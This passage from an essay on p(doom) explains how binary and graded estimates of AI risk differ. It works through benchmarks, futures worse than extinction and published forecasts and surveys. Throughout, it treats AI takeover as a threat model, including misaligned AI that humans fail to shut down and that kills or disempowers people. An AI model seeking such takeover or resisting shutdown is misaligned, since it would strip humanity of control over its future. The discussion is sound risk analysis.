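A lower benchmark can make the question more practical. Rob Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable "than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. In a note, Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours except that civilisation puts a huge effort into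 technical AI safety, rather than with one where God hands humanity a perfect program. For example, ten thousand top researchers might run as emulated brains on computers and work together for 200 subjective years, well before anyone builds artificial general intelligence.

This question asked about the probability of a drastic loss, so it belongs to the binary reading, but the same benchmark could serve for a graded estimate. The estimate would then exclude any value that humanity would squander even with excellent safety research, and count only the loss from neglecting that research. People would still have to imagine a very different world. One respondent who answered 20% found the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" confusing, because it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been far better or the destruction of the world. The answer was a compromise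 between the two readings, and the respondent would have given a lower number for destruction alone. The respondent also doubted that safety research could change by itself, since a civilisation that put so much effort into it would probably do far more about governance and ethics too.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference to Tomas's estimate. Suppose he thinks the future would have an expected value of 0.5 if humanity made the huge safety effort.

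| Benchmark | Its value | Loss if mediocre survival happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future (MacAskill and Trammell) | 1 | 70% | 62% |
| Future after a huge safety effort (Bensinger) | 0.5 | 40% | 25% |
| Future now expected (Greaves) | 0.3765 | 20% | 0% |

A future can be a near-total loss compared with the best feasible one and still be better than expected. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate their model with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if humanity survives. Those numbers imply an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. If humanity then survived and reached the future worth 10%, it would have lost 90% of the feasible value, but the outcome would be 25% better than expected. Greaves's definition would not count reaching that future as a catastrophe at any threshold.

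If we measure losses against current expectations, humanity can also lose nearly everything without a catastrophe. If humanity hands over control to AI systems in ten steps, and each step unexpectedly lowers the expected value of the future by 20%, the future loses 89% of the value that people originally expected. Yet no step counts as a catastrophe under a 50% threshold, because people measure each loss against expectations that the earlier steps have already lowered. Greaves's definition could still classify the whole process as a catastrophe if we counted the ten steps as a single event, whereas the loss measured against a fixed benchmark doesn't depend on how we divide history into events.

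Measuring value against the best feasible future can make wonderful futures sound worthless. In the online question session *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that people might hear that a future has one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value and picture something barren or neutral. That would be a mistake, because the best feasible future might be so good that a tiny fraction of its value is still marvellous. A graded p(doom) of 99.999% would accurately describe such a future, but almost everyone would misunderstand it.

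Many people would rather compare the future with the present. This comparison is useful for asking whether life will get worse, but it doesn't count missed opportunities as losses. If Tomas used a continuation of today's world as his benchmark and thought even his mediocre future was ten times as good, he would have to report that future as a loss of −900%.

### Futures worse than extinction

All of Tomas's futures are at least as good as extinction. A future dominated by suffering could be worse than extinction, with a value below 0 and a loss of more than 100%. Such a future affects the two readings very differently.

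Suppose Tomas moves one percentage point of probability from mediocre survival to a terrible future with a value of −100. His chance of losing more than 90% rises only from 25% to 26%, but his expected loss rises from 62% to 163%. Most of that expected loss now comes from a 1% chance, and because it exceeds 100%, he expects the future to be worse than extinction on average. The formula that averages over thresholds still works if it includes thresholds above 1, which account for nearly all of the increase.

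How much such futures matter therefore depends on how bad they could be. MacAskill describes draft work in which he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If the worst future produced as much suffering as the best feasible one would produce happiness, its value might then be between −4 and −10. A 1% chance of it would raise Tomas's expected loss to between 67% and 73%, though extinction and mediocre survival would still account for more of the total.

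Other moral views allow much greater losses. Someone might think that a happy civilisation living only in our solar system would already have nearly all the value a future could have, but that suffering gets worse without limit as it spreads. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that, on this view, a future that filled all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any chance of this greater than one in 10²² would make the expected value of human survival negative. Nobody can rule out such a future with that much confidence, so Tomas could be almost certain of a near-perfect future and still have to report an expected loss of over 100%.

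We could avoid this conclusion by limiting how bad a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi find such a limit very implausible. They imagine the whole solar system filled with beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering, and they argue that a version with ten times as many beings would be many times worse, perhaps ten times. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such a limit could have appalling results. If goods and bads count separately, and a world is already close to the limit, adding vast suffering would make almost no difference, so it could be worth creating in exchange for a little happiness. These objections are strong, but without a limit, the graded reading depends on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate.

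Greaves's definition also fails if the future is worse than extinction on average. The loss from extinction is then negative, and so is the required drop in expected value, which is a fraction of that loss. Even an event that changes nothing would therefore meet the definition. Greaves avoids the problem by assuming that premature extinction would be enormously bad.

A forecaster who takes futures worse than extinction seriously would do better to report their probability separately from the expected loss across all other futures. With a single average, readers could miss that most of the figure comes from one very uncertain guess.

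### If someone else would use the galaxies

So far, this section has counted extinction as zero value because an extinct humanity achieves nothing. But other civilisations might take humanity's place. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. They also think there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

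They define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, so whatever aliens would have achieved without us doesn't count in our favour. To allow for this, we can write the loss in a more general form, where V is now the total value of what happens in our part of the universe and Z is the value we treat as zero:

L = (B − V)/(B − Z)

Suppose aliens would make our part of the universe worth 0.1 on Tomas's scale if humanity went extinct, but a civilisation from Earth would keep them out. If extinction is the zero point, Z is 0.1. Extinction is still a 100% loss, and mediocre survival is now a loss of 78% instead of 70%. The future worth 0.01 becomes a loss of 110%, because it keeps out aliens who would have created more value with the same galaxies. Tomas's expected loss rises from 62% to 68%, although his views about what might happen on Earth haven't changed.

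An AI takeover that filled the galaxies with worthless structures would be worse than extinction on this scale. MacAskill and Trammell note that its value would not be near zero, so by their own test humanity's future would have "survived", with a very negative value. Preventing AI takeover would then count as improving a surviving future, and they don't want such improvements to look more important just because of this reclassification. For comparisons of this kind, they therefore prefer to set the zero point at a takeover by AIs that spread through space, feel nothing and pursue a valueless goal such as making paperclips.

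With that zero point, Tomas's expected loss is 61%. Human extinction is now a loss of exactly 90% rather than 100%, because the aliens who come later achieve a tenth of what was feasible. A binary reading that counts only losses of more than 90% as doom would therefore exclude human extinction.

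## How much value surviving futures are likely to hold

Futures in which humanity survives account for 52 of the 62 percentage points in Tomas's expected loss. How far a graded figure exceeds the probability of catastrophe depends mainly on how good the forecaster expects such futures to be.

MacAskill and Trammell's model, which multiplies the chance of surviving, S, by the expected value of a surviving future, F, makes this easy to see. Futures in which humanity doesn't survive drop out because they have almost no value. MacAskill describes the illustrative figures, an S of 80% and an F of 10%, as close to his own views. The probability of catastrophe is then 20%, and the expected loss is

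1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 92%

Catastrophe accounts for 20 of those 92 points. The other 72 come from futures in which humanity survives but achieves, on average, only a tenth of what it could have. If F were 90%, the same S would give an expected loss of 28%, and surviving futures would contribute only 8 points. A forecaster's expected loss could therefore rise from 28% to 92% while her estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 20%.

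MacAskill and Trammell also give three pairs of values that they think span a reasonable range.

| Probability of catastrophe (1 − S) | Value of surviving futures (F) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50% | 67.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 95.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.0% |

The lowest probability of catastrophe goes with the highest expected loss.

The model leaves out the possibility that humanity survives this century but dies out in a later one. MacAskill and Trammell drop it because they assume that nobody can affect it now, so it would scale the value of every action by the same factor. Leaving it out doesn't affect their comparison of actions, but it understates the expected loss. If S were 80%, F were 90%, and humanity had a 70% chance of surviving the later centuries, the expected loss would be about 50% rather than 28%.

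F also has to be an average over the worlds that survive. MacAskill and Trammell imagine a world equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. The plain averages are a 20% risk and an F of 10%, which would give the familiar 92% expected loss. But well-run worlds survive more often, so the average F among survivors is about 12% and the expected loss is about 90%.

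### Why the best futures might be a narrow target

The case for a low F comes mostly from two essays in *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching the best futures to sailing to an uninhabited island. *No Easy Eutopia* asks how large the island is, meaning how likely humanity would be to land on it without aiming for it. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether enough of the crew would steer towards it. The essays call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

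MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by observing that people often make enormous moral errors without noticing. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that accepted practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments, and even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery on farms, which they think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone who opposes abortion sees more than 70 million grave wrongs a year, while a socialist sees a world built on exploitation. These people can't all be right, but the world falls badly short by the standards of nearly all of them. This is good evidence that large moral errors are easy to make, but weaker evidence that one error typically eliminates more than half of the future's value, as a low F requires.

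MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even a rich and free society could lose most of its potential value through decisions that few of its inhabitants would regret. They have in mind a society much like what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, nature thrives, and there is hardly any suffering among people, animals or digital minds.

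One of its examples is digital minds. If people own them as they now own software, a vast population might live far worse lives than it could have. If digital minds can vote and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote humans, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important may see that as the loss of nearly all the future's value.

People with different theories of wellbeing mostly agree today about what helps people, because health and money are useful for almost any kind of good life. But a civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between those theories. It might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who have no friends and learn nothing, which would be excellent if only experience matters but a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter too. Similarly, some environmentalists would consider it ideal to leave most of the galaxies as a nature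 reserve, while people who want flourishing lives there would consider it a huge missed opportunity. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that there is often no safe option that would be great according to most reasonable moral views.

These errors would eliminate most of the future's value only if they lasted. Later generations have corrected some of the worst errors of the past. But MacAskill thinks AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and the first settlers of space could keep what they claim, so future generations might not be able to correct these errors.

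One flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future if the things that make a future good multiply together instead of adding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores only about 0.034. The best feasible future, by their 1-in-10,000 standard, would score about 0.64, so F would be about 5%. Averaging the factors instead would make F about 55%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether goods multiply, which the model assumes and does not test.

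*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that the factors in this model can't be negative, although humanity could easily create a future worse than extinction, for example by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. It also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. That would be true relative to a perfect score, but the best feasible future also scores lower as the number of factors grows. With a hundred factors, it would score about 10⁻²⁹. The average future would have about a tenth of the best feasible future's value, because a few extraordinarily good futures pull the average up, while the median future would have less than a trillionth of it.

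### Value that grows with resources and value that levels off

The largest disagreement about F concerns scale, as in the Solar System case. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. If value is proportional to the resources that people put to good use, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value than almost any others, so to achieve most of the feasible value, people would have to use most of the galaxies in very nearly the best way.

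The opposing view is that value levels off once everyone lives well. A second galaxy of happy people might be good, but it would matter far less than the first, so a tiny share of the cosmos could hold most of the available value. MacAskill and Assadi reject this view but find it intuitive. Their common-sense intuition is that no future could be so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This implies only that the utopia has at least a thousandth of the value of the best future. For F to be high, we must also prefer the guaranteed utopia to gambles with much better odds, such as a 50% chance of the best future.

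To see how much this matters, suppose that value levels off according to the formula

v(x) = x/(x + k)

where x is the number of star systems full of good lives, and k is the number needed to reach half of the maximum value. If k is a quarter of a star system, one star system has a value of 0.8, and the remaining 10²² or so that humanity could reach add only 0.2 between them.

Suppose Priya and Jonas agree on a forecast with three possible futures. Priya thinks value is proportional to resources, and Jonas thinks it levels off according to this formula.

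| Future | Probability | Value for Priya | Value for Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 85% | 10⁻²² | 0.8 |
| Ideal use of every reachable star system | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss | | 90% | 22% |

Priya sounds desperate and Jonas fairly hopeful, even though both give a 5% chance to extinction and a 95% chance to a future that nearly everyone alive today would love. If Priya used MacAskill and Trammell's cut-off for near-zero value, she would have to count that future as an existential catastrophe, and her binary figure would also be 90%.

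A ceiling on value makes Jonas an optimist only if it is low enough for a single thriving civilisation to achieve most of the maximum. If value reached half of its maximum only at a million star systems, one star system would have about a millionth of the maximum, and his expected loss would also be 90%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think it matters what the ceiling applies to. The universe may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, in which case humanity can make only a small difference to its total value. If the ceiling applies to that total, the curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, and Jonas would have to rank futures much as Priya does. He can avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. But he might then choose one option even when another gives the universe as a whole a better chance of reaching every level of value, which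 is hard to defend.

Suffering is a further problem for Jonas's formula. Suppose that humanity fills all 10²² star systems, and that one of them is full of misery. If Jonas applies the formula to good and bad lives separately, with the same curve for both, the good lives are worth almost 1 and the bad ones −0.8, for a total of about 0.2. A mostly great future would therefore require eliminating almost every trace of suffering, which is another very narrow target.

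He could instead subtract the bad lives from the good ones before applying the formula. But then a future would be no better than extinction if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out a much larger number of happy galaxies, and adding one happy star system would raise its value to 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it bizarre that such a small change could make so much difference. They conclude that the best futures are easy to reach only according to a narrow and rather implausible group of moral views.

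How much the suffering matters in practice depends on how likely it is. A commenter under *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, doubts that a future would contain many lives worse than death, except where someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat, because beings who wanted to die could end their lives. This is reassuring about people who are free and able to do so, but much less reassuring about animals or about digital minds that other people own.

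Priya's view also has the uncomfortable implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that something about this is intuitively wrong. Someone could reasonably find it harder to accept than any of the problems with Jonas's view.

People who aren't sure which moral view is right could average a future's value across the views. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, there are three equally likely views. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on one and 0.8 on the other two, so its average is about 0.53. With that average, Priya and Jonas's forecast gives an expected loss of about 45% of future value.

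This method assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view, which leads to strange results. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On this method, the discovery should have led people to give the proportional view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about things of a fixed size. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer methods on which more is at stake if value is proportional, which would push the shared estimate up towards Priya's 90%. But they don't draw firm conclusions, because comparing moral theories is so difficult.

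People who care chiefly about those who will exist could agree with Jonas without using any formula, since nobody is worse off if the galaxy goes unsettled. They might assign common-sense utopia almost full value and report an expected loss of about 5%, mostly from the deaths and lost years of people alive at the time of extinction. They could still have reason to choose a low F, because if a future civilisation mistreated trillions of digital minds, those minds would exist and their suffering would count.

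MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a similar attitude in a footnote. Someone might think the future is about as good as it can get if they and their friends and family live good lives and nothing terrible happens to everybody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a near-best future would be easy to reach by that standard, and reply mainly that their readers probably don't think this way. That may be true of their readers, but many other people who hear doom estimates probably do think this way.

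### Whether people would steer towards the best futures

Even if the target is narrow, F could be high. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Future people might likewise aim for the best future, with far better tools for working out what it is.

Superintelligent advisers could resolve many disagreements that are really about facts, and might reason about ethics better than any human. Wealth could help too. Suppose that what someone gets from their money is

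U = f(x) + y

where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on making the world better. The benefit of another pound spent on themselves, given by the slope of f, shrinks as x grows. Once it falls below the benefit of another pound spent on the world, everything extra goes to the world. Even people who care only slightly about doing good would then give away most of a large enough fortune.

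MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough. Some selfish desires might never be satisfied, such as wanting a longer life, more copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival. Billionaires already have far more than they need, but by the essay's rough estimate they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth could earn. People who do spend their fortunes on a cause might choose the wrong one, such as building ever more temples to their god.

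They also doubt that more reflection would lead people to agree. It could move their views further apart, just as two people who set out from the same place in different directions are still close after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who discover it don't want to act on it, or that people avoid learning it. If there isn't one, there is no obvious reason for different people to reach the same conclusions. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are the best, including many that no human has ever had.

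A commenter under *Against Maxipok* is more hopeful about people who want to do whatever turns out to be right. Such people would treat each other's moral opinions as evidence, and theorems show that reasonable people who pool their evidence tend to reach similar beliefs. Sharing information wouldn't settle disagreements between people committed to particular causes, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few people today are especially interested in discovering what is right, and see no reason to expect good advice alone to change that.

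They find trade more promising, because it could work even if most people never agreed. Suppose most people think value levels off, as Jonas does, and a small minority think it is proportional, as Priya does. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

Trade works much less well between groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, since every galaxy one group uses is lost to the other. The outcome then depends on how much the group with the best values controls at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in a hundred of the people who want to use the whole universe. The altruists would still need to agree among themselves about what to do with it.

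Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over some of their resources. If good and bad counted equally, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats in the worst possible way would lower the value of the future by only about two percentage points. If bad things counted a hundred times as much as good ones, it would make the future worse than extinction.

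In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. After hearing some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them in more depth. If S is 80%, this revision lowers the graded figure for expected loss only from over 99% to between 92% and 96%, even though it makes the expected value of the future at least five times as high.

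The same reasoning affects how much humanity would lose in an AI takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less likely than many people expect that humans would largely agree after enough reflection while AIs would want something completely different. If human nature isn't specific enough to lead people to the same narrow target, something about the world would have to do it, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that might influence AIs too. If humans don't converge, or if AIs converge with them, the difference in value between a human-controlled future and an AI-controlled one would be smaller than it first appears.

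### Clustered or spread out

The two readings would give similar estimates if nearly all futures were worth either almost nothing or almost as much as the best feasible one. Bostrom has suggested that civilisations might cluster like this because many that are good enough would gradually "asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough to a planet and lets others escape. They think the pull toward the best future is unlikely to be that strong. A single immortal dictator, for example, could take society in many directions, and might learn what is good without caring about it.

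Clustering could also happen if the best use of resources were vastly better than almost anything else people were likely to do with them. A civilisation would then produce a huge amount of value if it found and adopted that use, and comparatively little if it didn't. MacAskill and Assadi define this claim precisely enough to test in principle. It is true if the other beneficial uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value from the same resources.

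Evidence from human experience is mixed on how good experiences can get. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether you would give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. Most people probably wouldn't, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experiences are a thousand times better than the best they have had. But humans didn't evolve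 to be happy, so other minds might be capable of much greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because we can learn little from these comparisons about minds that don't exist yet.

Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the rest, the values of possible futures don't have to cluster, because different groups might control different parts of space and only some might adopt the best use. If those groups controlled 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its potential value, and any other share would be possible too. One commenter under *Against Maxipok* similarly thinks the value of the future depends mostly on how much of the universe people use according to the results of long and thorough reflection.

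Another commenter argues that futures would cluster again if space were divided among a very large number of groups. Suppose there are a thousand groups of equal size, each with an independent 10% chance of adopting the best use. Their successes and failures would mostly average out, so a surviving future would almost certainly hold between 7% and 13% of the value of the best feasible future. The commenter is right that futures would form two clusters, one near zero and one near 10%. But with a 20% probability of catastrophe, the expected loss would still be 92%, because even the higher cluster is far below the best feasible future.

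In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi chose an unnecessarily strong version of the clustering claim, which Bostrom might not have accepted. Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version more plausible: most of the ways humanity could become permanently stuck on a worse path would deprive it of more than 90% of the value it could otherwise have had. Exceptions would include a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

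If Cotton-Barratt is right, the two readings could nearly agree, but at a high figure. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction, a 75% chance that humanity survives but is stuck on a path that loses more than 90% of the future's value, and a 20% chance of a near-perfect future. If catastrophe means losing more than 90% of that value, its probability is 80%, and the expected loss is between about 73% and 80%.

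## What published estimates refer to

Almost all published p(doom) figures are probabilities, including the high ones. Someone who reports 80% usually means that something bad has an 80% chance of happening, and often counts many outcomes besides everyone dying as bad. Most high figures are therefore estimates of whether a binary event will happen, with a low threshold for what counts as doom.

Hardly anyone has published a graded estimate, meaning one of the expected fraction of future value lost. MacAskill comes closest. The values of S and F that he calls close to his own imply an expected loss of 92%, while public lists of well-known people's p(doom) figures give his as 1–10%. These figures are compatible because the 1–10% refers to a catastrophe from AI and most of the 92% comes from futures in which humanity survives, so a reader could not infer the 92% from the 1–10%.

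### Three answers from one forecaster

Paul Christiano published a list of his probabilities in April 2023, after people misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast. He may well give different numbers today, but the list is still the best example of how many different figures one person can honestly report. He used "powerful" AI to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | How it breaks down |
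|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those AIs go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover, 9% from mass death without a takeover, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

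Any of the three could be called his p(doom). Within a week, a newspaper ran a headline giving a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'", and public lists still give his figure as 50%. That is a fair rounding of the last row, but reading it as the chance of dying more than doubles his estimate of that chance. Of the 46 percentage points in the last row, 26 come from futures in which most people are still alive ten years later.

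One reader made the opposite mistake, thinking that Christiano put the chance of an irreversibly messed-up future closer to 20% than to 50%. The reader's own estimate was 80–90%, so the two still disagreed, but by much less than the reader had thought.

Christiano's 46% is the probability of an irreversibly messed-up future. He didn't say how much value such a future would lack, so the figure isn't an expected loss either. If "messed up" means losing more than half of the value, his expected loss is between 23% and 73%, by the limits that connect the two readings. If it means losing more than 90%, the range is 41% to 95%.

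He did give something close to a graded estimate, but of deaths rather than lost value. When a reader asked whether "dying" meant literally everyone, he said he meant more than half of humanity, and that the probability of this was fairly close to the average fraction of humanity he expected to be killed. The two numbers are similar if AI is likely to kill either very few people or nearly all of them. Both could still be far below the expected fraction of future value lost, since humanity might lose most of its future in a takeover that kills no one.

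In a more recent example, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, in 2026 put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt that a takeover would kill half of the people then alive on average and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Together, these numbers imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period, and expected deaths of about 18% of people. Shlegeris could therefore report 35%, 18% or 9%, depending on whether he was estimating the chance of takeover, the expected share of people killed or the chance of extinction.

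None of these numbers is precise. Christiano told readers to treat his as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. That variation is about as large as the gap between his 20% and 46% estimates. But the order of those two wouldn't change from day to day, because he counts the death of most humans as one way of messing up the future.

### Similar fears, different figures

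Two people can nearly agree on the chance of human extinction by 2050 and still report p(doom) values that differ by a factor of five. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in August 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he saw at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. A LessWrong commenter who thought Buterin overconfident gave 10% for extinction by 2050 but 60% for doom. Extinction by 2050 therefore accounts for at least three quarters of Buterin's p(doom) and only a sixth of the commenter's. Some of the remainder could be extinction after 2050, but the commenter's main argument was that doom need not involve early extinction.

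Another commenter put the probability of extinction at 20–40% but had "very high" expectations of doom in the sense of losing most of the cosmic endowment. The person on the other side of the discussion used "doom" to mean a universe full of AIs with no moral worth, and cared mainly about staying alive, the survival of friends and family, and a distant future whose inhabitants share some human values. Their apparent disagreement about the danger of AI was partly about which losses matter.

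Low figures need the same care. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A critical review on LessWrong gives a p(doom) of only 2.6%. This figure is the reviewer's own and not MacAskill's, although the review quotes MacAskill just before giving it. MacAskill's summary offers 1–40% as an example of a reasonable range for the risk of AI takeover. The reviewer reaches 2.6% by multiplying five estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed:

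0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

These are a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, a 30% chance that better methods don't fix this, a 40% chance that humanity fails to shut AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone.

The review first defines this as the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone". It later calls the same 2.6% a credence in extinction and compares it with a person's chance of dying in a car accident. That comparison is valid only if nearly every takeover kills everyone, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Greenblatt all doubt.

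The reviewer adds a chance of perhaps 8% that AI leads in some other way to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The reviewer also thinks that most of the value humanity could lose is in futures that are merely much worse than they could be, but the review doesn't estimate this loss. If surviving futures were worth, on average, half as much as the best feasible future, and the other outcomes were worth nothing, the expected loss would be about 55%, more than twenty times the p(doom) that readers will remember.

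Some very high figures are conditional. One commenter on Christiano's list gave at least 95% for doom if humanity's attempts to govern AI fail, and declined to give a firm number for how likely that was. Christiano's own figures assume that people will do their best to prevent a disaster. He thought the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans built might rise from 15% to about 50% without any effort to avoid it. The commenter's 95% and Christiano's 15% are therefore not directly comparable, since only the first assumes that the attempts fail.

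### What surveys have asked

Surveys define the outcome for their respondents, so their results should be easier to interpret. The results below are ordered roughly from the narrowest outcome to the broadest. The first comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting exercise, which had 169 participants. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that existential risk specialists gave the highest median estimate of any group.

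| Survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 forecasting exercise, existential risk specialists | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% | – |
| 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction from AI, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
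| 2021 survey of 75 people working on AI risk | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger's 2021 survey, first question | Future "drastically less" valuable because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger's 2021 survey, second question | Future "drastically less" valuable because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |

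Estimates for broader outcomes are mostly higher, but the surveys also reached very different people. The 2023 survey went to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, while most of the safety leaders had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger sent his two questions to about 117 people in May 2021, and 44 answered. They included people at OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked. Their answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. Some years earlier, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in the first question. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations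 gave an answer above 10% to that question.

The respondents' comments show that they were estimating different things. The respondent who gave 98% expected "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips". Another gave 50% on the second question but counted futures in which humanity never develops advanced AI, since a nearly ideal future might require it. Under a narrower interpretation, their answer would have been about 15%. A third, who also gave 50%, included worlds in which AI satisfies everyone's preferences after shaping them into something arbitrary. People in such a world might be content, even though humans who had reflected along a slightly different path wouldn't like it.

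One respondent answered 20% after trying to "split the difference" between a great future that fell short and the destruction of the world. That figure is neither the probability of destruction nor an expected loss, but the survey's medians and means combine it with answers from people who chose one interpretation.

The other 2021 survey asked about an "existential catastrophe", using Bostrom's definition. Its median was 10%, a third of the median for Bensinger's second question. This is surprising because its question should, if anything, have produced higher estimates. It also covered deliberate misuse of AI and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

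The wording may explain part of the gap. "Drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe", which some respondents may have taken to mean extinction despite the definition. A commenter under *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* suggested that Bensinger's phrase would lead to especially high answers, because humans are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small differences in the setup could have huge effects on the future.

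But the surveys differed in other ways too. Of the people who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the other. MIRI's staff were unusually pessimistic, with a median of 70% on the second question. They can't explain the whole gap, though, since the median was still 26% among respondents who named another employer. The other survey went to more small organisations and fewer AI researchers, and was long enough to put off busy people. Its respondents also had to choose from a list of percentages that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents, on the other hand, may have known that he considered the risk high. The surveys had only 44 and 75 answers, so chance could also have contributed to the gap.

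Nobody can separate the effect of the wording from these other factors. The comments are better evidence that wording matters, because in them the same person gives different numbers for different interpretations.

The February 2026 survey combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, and its respondents disagreed about what counted as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. A third excluded futures in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many of their values. The median of 25% therefore includes some futures that the respondents might not consider bad and leaves out others that a broader definition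 of disempowerment would include.

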